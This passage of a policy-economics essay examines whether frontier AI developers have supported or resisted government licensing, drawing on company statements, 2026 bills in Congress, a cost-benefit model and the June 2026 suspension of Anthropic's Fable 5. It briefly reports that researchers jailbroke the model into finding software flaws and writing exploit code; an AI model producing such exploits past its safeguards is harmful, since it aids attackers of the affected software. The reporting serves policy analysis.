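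Smith's plea falls well short of formally withdrawing the 2023 blueprint. When Pielemeier and colleagues compared the companies' positions in November 2026, they still used the blueprint as Microsoft's main policy statement. They also quoted Smith's complaint that the current American patchwork amounts to "regulation without transparent or complete rules". That complaint is consistent with wanting either a proper licence or fewer rules.

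Anthropic spent 2025 supporting the transparency laws in California and New York, which don't make anyone wait for permission.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published detailed plans in June 2026, and Anthropic's gave the government the most power. In the accompanying essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposes basing AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to submit their models to outside testing, and the government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

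The comparison with aircraft, which need approval before they enter service, suggests a stricter rule than the one Anthropic wrote down. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless an agency or court intervened. The agency would look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
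- The evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

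The timetable could make it hard to stop a dangerous model before release. When developers deploy a model, they would have to publish a system card describing its abilities, tests and risks. They would publish a broader risk report only every six months, and the outside evaluator would review the latest one. Officials might therefore not see much of the evidence until release day or later. They would then use their blocking power mainly to withdraw a released model or hold back the next one, unless lawmakers required the documents earlier.

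Anthropic is also firmer about the principle than about the mechanism. Its framework recommends fines for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, but lists ways of blocking a model only as "possible approaches". Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) says Amodei wants an agency that can block releases "from Day 1". Yet Anthropic's own summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, allows lawmakers to begin with a "lighter-touch approach". The only licence in the main proposal is one the government might issue to evaluators.

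The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the size thresholds in Anthropic's proposal would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Anthropic was therefore proposing to let officials block deployments of its own models as well as those of its closest competitors.

In 2024, Anthropic wanted California to wait for harm before punishing developers. Amodei says the risks have since become concrete, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier models pose to cybersecurity. He also thinks governments may need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. Licensing would be an obvious candidate, though he does not mention it.

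### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models but not block them. OpenAI argues against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper" and wants independent researchers and private evaluators to be able to test models at the same time.

Several features of the plan would still put pressure on developers. A developer would have to publish what CAISI found and how it responded, so the public would know if it ignored a warning. Federal agencies could use frontier models on government devices only if the models had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so developers would need one to sell to the government for that use. The blueprint also leaves CAISI free to "take on new responsibilities" as risks become clearer, without specifying any.

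In the blueprint it published on June 2, OpenAI rules out giving CAISI the power to halt releases. In the public policy agenda published a day later, OpenAI (2026) asks for required evaluations and does not mention blocking releases. Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI has not addressed whether CAISI should have this power, which is true of the agenda but not of the blueprint.

By September, OpenAI's language had become stronger. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that would bind only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop.

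A standard for stopping needs an enforcer, but Lehane did not name an agency or court for that role. He promised that OpenAI would pause development or deployment when it could not make a system safe enough, and he pointed readers to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law. His essay is compatible with a power to block releases, but he did not call for one.

Altman's international proposals have changed less than his domestic ones, which no longer include a licence. In their May 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, Altman argued in the Financial Times in July 2026 for a US-led forum based on the same model.

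### Google's two versions and Meta's refusal

Google's June 2026 paper proposes an industry-funded frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), supervised by a federal agency. Developers would certify themselves before a major release and would not have to wait for a response.

Other passages give the FARO a larger role. Google wants it to "standardize and verify" safety practices before frontier models reach the American market, and hopes that foreign governments will automatically accept models the FARO has verified. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, developers could be required to submit to audits of their models' safety as well as their company's procedures. Google also lists state bar associations among its precedents. A lawyer generally can't practise in an American state without admission to its bar, so a FARO that followed that example would be a licensing body.

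Google also proposes protections for the companies under review. Industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board alongside independent directors. Developers could respond to an auditor's criticisms before the report became final, and the reports would stay confidential. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, says the plan would protect people "without impacting progress". He also calls the audits "voluntary", which is hard to reconcile with the white paper's suggestion that some could later become compulsory.

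The body that Hassabis described in July has a clearer path to mandatory testing. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests proved effective, they could become mandatory for any model that a company wanted to distribute in the United States, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports.

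Accounts of the plan differ on how early developers would have to submit their models. Fortune reports at least 30 days before release, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports up to 30 days. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that wants to release quickly, because 30 days is the minimum wait in the first version and the maximum in the second.

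Even compulsory tests would not be a licence if developers had to take them but did not have to pass. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, and told Axios that the heads of the other major AI companies agreed "at a high level".

Meta's position is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release in his 2026 essay *The Future Is for Everyone* and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. The essay does not mention outside audits, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept in some form. Zuckerberg objects to delay, so his argument would apply to a compulsory evaluation as well as a licence.

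### The bills in Congress

A company's opinion of a bill is better evidence than its opinion of regulation in general, because a bill specifies who would have the power to stop which activities. OpenAI has given a partial opinion of the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced on July 23, 2026. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), the original bill would impose duties that vary with a developer's size, including publishing information about models, hiring independent auditors and reporting incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to obtain permission.

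In September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for "parts of" the bill, and as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had already proposed mandatory yearly audits in its June blueprint, so the new step was supporting a provision that Congress was considering.

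Hashim and colleagues reported that by December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had been revised to also let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI had supported the audits in September, before this addition, so its support is not evidence of its view on blocking models. The June blueprint had rejected such a power.

In the statements described here, no company takes a position on the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, or on the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Lehane wrote in September that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not say which proposals he meant.

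The companies' earlier plans offer some clues to how they might view these bills. The MONITOR Act contradicts OpenAI's blueprint and Zuckerberg's essay, and it goes further than Anthropic's framework. The SAFE AI Act is closer to what Anthropic requested, although the company might still object to its details. But positions can change quickly. In the same September essay, Lehane endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

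### How many companies have resisted licensing?

| Company | Year | Instrument | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | 2024 | SB 1047 (audits and court action, no licence) | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Required vetting before release | Called it "disastrous" |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Compulsory federal evaluation, with no power to block | Proposed it |
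| OpenAI | 2026 | Independent audits in the FRONTIER Act | Supported them |
| Microsoft | 2023 | Licensing of models and data centres | Proposed it |
| Microsoft | 2025 | AI regulation in general | Urged a light touch |
| Anthropic | 2023 | Safety tests that a model must pass before release | Proposed them |
| Anthropic | 2024 | SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Release-blocking power | Proposed it |
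| Google | 2023 | A new AI agency | Preferred existing regulators |
| Google | 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed it |
| Google | 2026 | Certification through an industry-funded body | Proposed it; Hassabis would allow compulsory tests later |
| Meta | 2023 | Regulation of AI research and development | Its chief AI scientist opposed it |
| Meta | 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed it |
| Meta | 2026 | Review before release | Rejected it |
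| xAI | 2024 | SB 1047 | Musk supported it |

The claim that most frontier developers have resisted licensing is only loosely true. Of these six companies, two have clearly rejected government approval before release: OpenAI in 2026, and probably in 2025, and Meta in 2026. Google is a third if its preference for other arrangements counts as resistance. A majority requires also counting Microsoft because of Smith's appeal for light regulation in 2025, even though Microsoft has not withdrawn its published licensing plan.

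The claim that leading AI companies oppose licensing is false for 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licences and Anthropic proposed something similar. The 2024 letters about SB 1047 don't support the claim either, because the bill would not have created a licence. Anthropic did not clearly oppose licensing in any of these years, and the table's only entry for xAI is Musk's support for a different kind of rule.

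None of the six companies proposed a new licensing plan in 2026, although Anthropic asked for a power to block releases and Hassabis suggested tests that could become one. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will seek control over entry when they have the political power to get it. These firms had that chance in 2026, when several frontier AI bills were being developed in Congress, but the two that had previously asked for licensing did not ask again.

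## Would a licence have protected the leading AI companies?

A company's net gain from a licence over a year is

E − F − D − H

- E is the extra profit it makes because the licence keeps rivals out or raises their costs.
- F is the cost of complying, such as lawyers, tests and security.
- D is the profit it loses because its own models come out later.
- H is the expected loss from a refusal, or from conditions attached to an approval: the probability of each multiplied by what it would cost.

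F may extend beyond the federal rule. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as a floor that states can build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so a developer might have to meet federal requirements and those of several states at once.

H covers more than outright refusals. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If a licence came with that condition, it could set a leader back more than having one model refused, because it would slow every later model while rivals not subject to the rule caught up.

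### A profitable licence and an unprofitable one

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company sells access to its models and releases two new ones a year, each after a 60-day review. Compliance costs it $100 million a year. There is a 5 percent chance that the regulator refuses a model, which would cost the company $4 billion, so H is $200 million.

Suppose the licence binds every developer that could sell to the company's customers. Two would-be competitors give up, which is worth $1.5 billion a year to the company. Each review delay costs the company only $100 million, because few customers leave when every rival has to wait too.

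If foreign developers, open-weight developers and start-ups escaped the same licence, it would keep out hardly anyone, and each review would cost $600 million as customers switched to newer models.

| $ million a year | Every rival needs a licence | Many rivals escape |
|---|---|---|
| E: rivals kept out | +1,500 | +200 |
| F: compliance | −100 | −100 |
| D: delay | −200 | −1,200 |
| H: refusal or conditions | −200 | −200 |
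| **Net gain** | **+1,000** | **−1,300** |

Compliance and the risk of refusal cost the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from E and D, which depend on who else needs a licence. If every rival needs one, the company profits as long as the chance of refusal is below 30 percent. If many rivals don't need one, it loses $1.1 billion a year even when approval is certain.

### Who else has to wait

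Suppose three leading companies finish new models on January 1, February 1 and March 1. After 60-day reviews, they release them on March 2, April 2 and April 30, in the same order and with the same gaps. Each model also stays on sale for as long as it otherwise would have, because its successor is also delayed by 60 days. The companies still lose some revenue, because each model is two months older when it goes on sale than it would be without a review, and some customers will pay less for it.

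This changes if a rival needs no licence. Suppose the rival matches the January model on June 30, 180 days after the leader finished it. Without a licensing requirement, the leader would have had 180 days of sales before the rival arrived. A 60-day review cuts that to 120 days, and a 180-day review leaves none.

*Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. A company that accepts a short review can't be sure that it will stay short.

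The effect of a licensing review also depends on how the rival catches up. A rival that trains its model independently can close the gap while the leader waits for approval. But some developers use distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs. If they depend on public access to the leader's model, they can't start until the leader releases it, so the review delays them too.

Even among licensed companies, uneven reviews can change the order in which models are released. If the regulator spends 120 days reviewing a model finished in January and 60 days on one finished in February, the February model comes out about a month before the other. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The commentary suggests that with only about five frontier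 labs, government assessments could be faster than private ones.

The leading companies accept some delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two rivals that slow down together each lose less than they would alone, but their pledges do not bind anyone else.

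### Which developers would a licence cover?

The coverage thresholds in California, New York and Illinois law are a likely starting point for any American licence, although none of these states licenses AI models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers of such models must still publish a short report on each one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

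New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers according to their research spending instead of the size of their models.

| Law or proposal | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, never became law) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million in computing costs for the model |
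| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties |
| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue for any duties, $500 million for the strictest |
| European Union AI Act | More than 10²⁵, but the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the leaders' | None |
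| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example (2025) | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion on AI research and development |

A licence with a high revenue or spending threshold would reverse Stigler's case. In trucking and banking, newcomers needed permission to enter markets where established firms already operated. Here the established firms would need permission for each new model, while most newcomers would not. The leaders would bear F, D and H, and E would be close to zero for every entrant below the threshold. Sponsors of federal bills also want narrow coverage. Rep. Scott Franklin said that the original FRONTIER Act focused only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

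Which entrants avoid the strictest rules depends on whether the rules measure revenue or spending. SB 53 counts revenue from any source, so Meta's advertising income would put it in the strictest category even if it earned nothing from AI. A start-up that had raised $3 billion but sold nothing would face only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that start-up as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

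A threshold based only on computing power covers more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A licence with no revenue or spending test would therefore burden more small developers every year and increasingly resemble Stigler's case. The regulator would also have far more models to review, which could lengthen the wait for everyone.

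Some strong competitors stay below the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would not meet California's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below it too, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It did so by using more computing power on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more companies to reach the frontier if such methods replaced ever larger training runs. Leading companies would then need a licence while some of their competitors would not.

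### Can a threshold still protect the leaders?

A start-up just below the threshold may decide not to grow past it. Suppose a licence costs $100 million a year and applies above $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $490 million in revenue, which keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, would have to reach $690 million just to recover the cost of the licence. That might deter a company with modest prospects, though not one that expects to reach $5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of similar behaviour with computing thresholds, where developers could exploit unclear definitions to keep their models just under the limit.

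A licensing requirement may also deter investors long before a start-up is large enough to need a licence. The day after Altman's 2023 testimony, the economist Joshua Gans argued that start-ups usually begin small and expand if they succeed, so a future licence lowers the most that an investor can hope to earn. He thought this would discourage entry, especially if incumbents helped to write the criteria. The effect depends on how much a licence would cost compared with the potential return. A cost of $100 million a year would hardly deter investors who hope to own part of the next OpenAI, but a serious risk of being refused a licence might deter them.

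Thresholds can also come down. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and in the law's findings the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models and asked that regulators be able to update the rules. A year later it proposed a computing threshold ten times lower, although the proposal's revenue and spending tests would still have exempted most start-ups.

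Lobbying has so far raised California's revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that legislators increased it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. Raising the threshold would not have helped large companies if they had wanted SB 53 to hold back smaller competitors.

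Gans also suggested that licensed incumbents could buy successful start-ups cheaply. A start-up would have to choose between seeking its own licence and selling itself to a company with one. Gans compared such start-ups to biotechnology firms, which often sell themselves to pharmaceutical companies that know how to get a drug approved.

Suppose a start-up is worth $2 billion to a licensed owner. Getting its own licence would cost it $500 million in money and lost time, so it is worth only $1.5 billion on its own. A single licensed buyer could buy it for slightly more than $1.5 billion. If several licensed companies bid, they would push the price towards $2 billion, removing most of the discount.

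The discount also applies only if the start-up needs a licence. Gans was responding to Altman's proposal, which did not say how small a developer could be and still need one. With a threshold like the one in California's SB 53, a start-up well below the threshold could keep operating without a licence. Selling itself to a large company would end that exemption, because SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliated companies together.

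### How much protection do the leaders already have?

A licence would add little protection at the frontier, because the cost of training already keeps out many rivals. The most expensive training run of 2017 cost about $600,000, according to *Certified Safe*. By 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, and the trend pointed to $1 billion by 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A licence costing $100 million a year would matter to companies on that scale, but it would exclude few that could otherwise afford to compete.

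The leaders have much less protection from companies that stay slightly behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, which followed that December.

Two trends reduce the share of the leader's computing power that a follower needs. Each new generation of leading models takes far more computing power than the last, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach any level of performance. Suppose the computing power used for leading models quadruples every year, roughly the trend that *Certified Safe* reported in 2024. The best model of six months ago then took half as much as today's. If better algorithms have since halved the computing power needed to match that older model, a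 follower can match it with a quarter of what the leader uses today.

Some reported costs make following the leading companies look even cheaper than it is. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's statement that it trained one of its models for $294,000. That figure covered only the final stage of training and left out DeepSeek's earlier research and the several million dollars it spent on the underlying model.

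The estimate of a six-month gap is also old, since Goldstein and Salib take it from an article published in November 2024. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still trail the leading closed models by some months. If the gap is still about six months, a 60-day review that did not apply to Chinese developers would shorten an American leader's head start by a third.

New methods also spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by July 2025 nearly every other frontier company, including Google and DeepSeek, had copied the approach.

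A large user base might have protected the leaders. A popular social network is hard to challenge because people join the one their friends already use, and a popular chatbot could similarly have collected so much data from its users that no competitor could match it. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage has faded. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed problems matter more than having many users.

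A licence would therefore be most valuable to the leaders if it stopped cheap followers, but these are the hardest rivals for an American regulator to reach. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models. The followers would lose many business customers, but people could still download their models and run them on their own machines. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was narrower than this and exempted less capable open-source models.

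### Which companies would gain?

The formula gives different answers for companies that make money in different ways.

For an open-weight publisher, the sum is usually negative. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a cautious regulator would have good reason to refuse permission or to forbid publication of the weights. It also gains little when a licence removes other sellers, because it gives the model away. Meta's opposition to regulating AI research in 2023 and to SB 1047 in 2024 fits the formula, although neither dispute was about a federal licence. Zuckerberg's 2026 warning about delaying a model "even by a month" fits less well, since Meta's advertising income would continue during a delay.

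A venture investor in many start-ups should oppose licensing for the reasons Gans gives, but less strongly if small firms are exempt. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm, campaigned against SB 1047 even though the bill's $100 million cost floor would have exempted nearly all start-ups. Many start-ups build their products on other companies' open-weight models, though, so a rule that stopped Meta from publishing new ones could hurt even exempt start-ups.

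A chip maker such as Nvidia would not need a licence to sell chips, and it sells to both leaders and followers. If approval before training meant fewer training runs, it would sell fewer chips. It would also lose bargaining power if only a few large developers remained, because they are the customers most able to design their own chips, as Google already does. The formula therefore predicts that a chip maker will oppose approval before training and care less about approval before release.

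A cloud provider loses little from delays, since its customers keep running older models. A licence for large data centres could help it, because smaller competitors would find the fixed costs harder to bear. Microsoft proposed such a licence in 2023. But Google, which also has a large cloud business, argued against a new AI agency that same year. Google also sells advertising and access to its own models, and because these businesses have different interests, the formula gives no firm prediction of its position.

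Free models that nearly match a closed-model company's own hold down the prices it can charge for access, so the company would profit greatly from a licensing rule that removed them. But most of its income depends on new releases, so a delayed or refused licence would be expensive. It should support a licence that is fast and binds every rival, and oppose one that is slow and that many rivals escape.

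OpenAI's record fits this prediction fairly well. OpenAI had a comfortable lead when Altman suggested a licensing agency in May 2023, two months after it released GPT-4. By the time he called required vetting "disastrous" in May 2025, DeepSeek had recently shown how quickly others could follow, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI more. But such a fit is easy to find in hindsight, and Altman may have changed his mind for other reasons.

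The formula is worse at explaining the positions of xAI and Anthropic, which sell the same kind of product. In 2024 xAI was still catching up, so it had reason to fear new burdens on developers, yet Musk supported SB 1047. In 2026 Anthropic asked for a power that could block its own releases, with thresholds that would exempt most start-ups. Under that plan E would be small and H could be large, so a company that cared only about profit should have opposed it.

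Anthropic might still profit if the rule cost its large rivals more than it cost Anthropic. In its SB 53 endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the law would require what Anthropic and several other labs already did, and that without such a law companies might cut back their safety work to compete. If Anthropic would test its models carefully anyway, a legal duty to test adds little to its costs and forces less careful rivals to spend more. But this explanation holds only if Anthropic would keep paying for those tests without a law, even when its competitors did not.

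## What other self-interested reasons could lead a company to oppose licensing?

A company that expected to gain overall from licensing might still oppose it, because the officials who grant licences can ask for something in return. Stigler wrote about industries that pay politicians for favours. Fred McChesney, a law professor, argued that companies also pay politicians to leave them alone.

### Officials who can put a price on permission

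*Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (McChesney, 1987) notes that interest groups organise to avoid losses from government as well as to win gains. Politicians can profit from the fear of such losses, a practice the paper calls rent extraction. A politician proposes a tax, a price control or a ban. The companies it would hurt offer campaign contributions or something else of value, and the politician drops the proposal. *High Plains Drifters* (McChesney, 1998) points out that a company will pay as much to escape a $1 million tax as to obtain a $1 million favour.

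State politicians call such proposals "milker bills" in California and "fetcher bills" in Illinois. In 1987, Representative Jim Leach introduced a bill in Congress to curb speculation in financial futures, and an Illinois colleague told him it was shaping up as a classic fetcher bill. Cardiss Collins, who had received $24,500 from the futures industry's political committees, was one of the first to defend the traders. Leach may simply have wanted less speculation, but even a sincere bill can bring in money for the politicians who oppose it.

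Companies are most exposed to this kind of threat when they invest heavily at the start and need years of sales to earn the money back. *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (McChesney, 2002) gives the example of brewers facing a $1 tax on a six-pack. They have already paid for their plants and advertising, so they would give up a lot to stop the tax.

A frontier developer is an extreme case. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model and expects to earn $1.5 billion from it after running costs. Before training, it would give up at most $500 million for permission, because anything more would make the project lose money. After training, the $1 billion is already spent, so the developer would give up as much as $1.5 billion for permission to sell the model. Officials therefore have more leverage if they decide after training than if they give a final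 answer before it. If they used all of that leverage, developers would stop training models. McChesney expects politicians to take only part of what they could.

The evidence for rent extraction is thin. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998) describes how McChesney tested the theory on President Clinton's health care plan, which would have regulated drug prices. Drug companies' share prices fell after Clinton's election and did not recover when the Democrats dropped the plan in September 1994, or when the Republicans won Congress two months later. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to escape the plan. But share prices would also have stayed low if investors expected another attempt at price controls. McChesney admitted that he had no compelling evidence that politicians sell protection more often than favours.

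If the theory is right, a company should worry more about how much discretion officials have than about how strict a licence is. It should want published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, and it might accept a demanding standard if officials had to apply it as written.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026, AI developers learned how much discretion American officials already had. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks.

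Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without an export licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to do it (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

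Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no details. The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon then took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

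On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by the count in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to bring the model back. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

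Lutnick's order was called a licence, but it worked as a power to block releases, because both models were already lawfully in use. If rivals need about six months to match a leading model, 19 days is roughly a tenth of the head start. The lasting damage could be larger. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove suggests that the government's ability to switch off Anthropic's models at any time could hinder the listing.

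OpenAI also lost some freedom, though it received no comparable order. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since officials had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

This episode shows how exposed a developer is to official threats, but it is weak evidence that officials used the threat to extract rents. Anthropic gave them valuable computing power and early access while it was trying to get its product back, but both were for security testing, which an official worried about security would also have wanted. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ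 (2026).

Sidak thinks companies would often do better to sue than to pay, because a court may strike down the threatened rule. He cites local telephone companies that persuaded a federal appeals court to suspend and then strike down rules on the prices they could charge competitors to use their networks. But in 1999, after Sidak wrote, the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the regulator's authority over those prices. Anthropic might have had a good case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It was also doubtful that letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it.

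A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Anthropic negotiated instead and got the controls lifted a week later. Unless a judge quickly suspends an order, a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays competitive, so suing protects an AI developer less than it protects a telephone company.

Commerce acted in June 2026 without any AI licensing law, so the episode is not an argument against licensing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A licensing law with clear criteria and deadlines could have protected Anthropic better, provided that it replaced the export power instead of adding a second way to block a model.

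Anthropic responded much as the theory predicts for a company worried about discretion. In its statement objecting to the order, it repeated its support for a power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was set out in law and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's June 2 plan would instead protect developers by denying the testing agency a veto and letting a company release its model if the agency missed a deadline. OpenAI published it ten days before Lutnick's letter, so the letter can't have prompted it.

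### Rules that create rents and rules that tax them

Companies also care about what kind of rule they face. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that polluting firms prefer direct limits on pollution to a tax on it, even if both would cut pollution by the same amount. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* summarises their argument that governments so often choose direct limits because the regulated firms prefer them and have the political means to get them.

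Suppose ten firms each sell 100 units at $10, which just covers their costs. The government wants total sales to fall from 1,000 units to 800, and at that level customers would pay $12. A tax of $2 a unit would achieve this, with the extra $2 going to the government. The government could instead let each existing firm sell 80 units and admit no new ones. Customers would still pay $12, but each firm would keep the extra $2 a unit, or $160. Both rules have the same effect on customers and pollution, but under the second the firms keep the $1,600 that the government would have collected in tax.

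American environmental policy broadly fits this argument. In *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) found that when the United States used tradeable pollution permits, it nearly always gave them to existing polluters for free instead of auctioning them. But they cautioned that nobody had verified the theories behind this pattern, and that Buchanan and Tullock had simply assumed industry would get the rule it wanted.

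An AI licence could resemble either rule. If the government gave a few existing developers permanent licences and refused to issue more, those developers would collect rents, as the ten firms do under the quota. If it required a separate approval for every new model, admitted any developer that passed and exempted start-ups, the leading companies would bear costs without much protection. The MONITOR Act is closer to the second kind, so a company could oppose it and still welcome a licence that limited the number of competitors.

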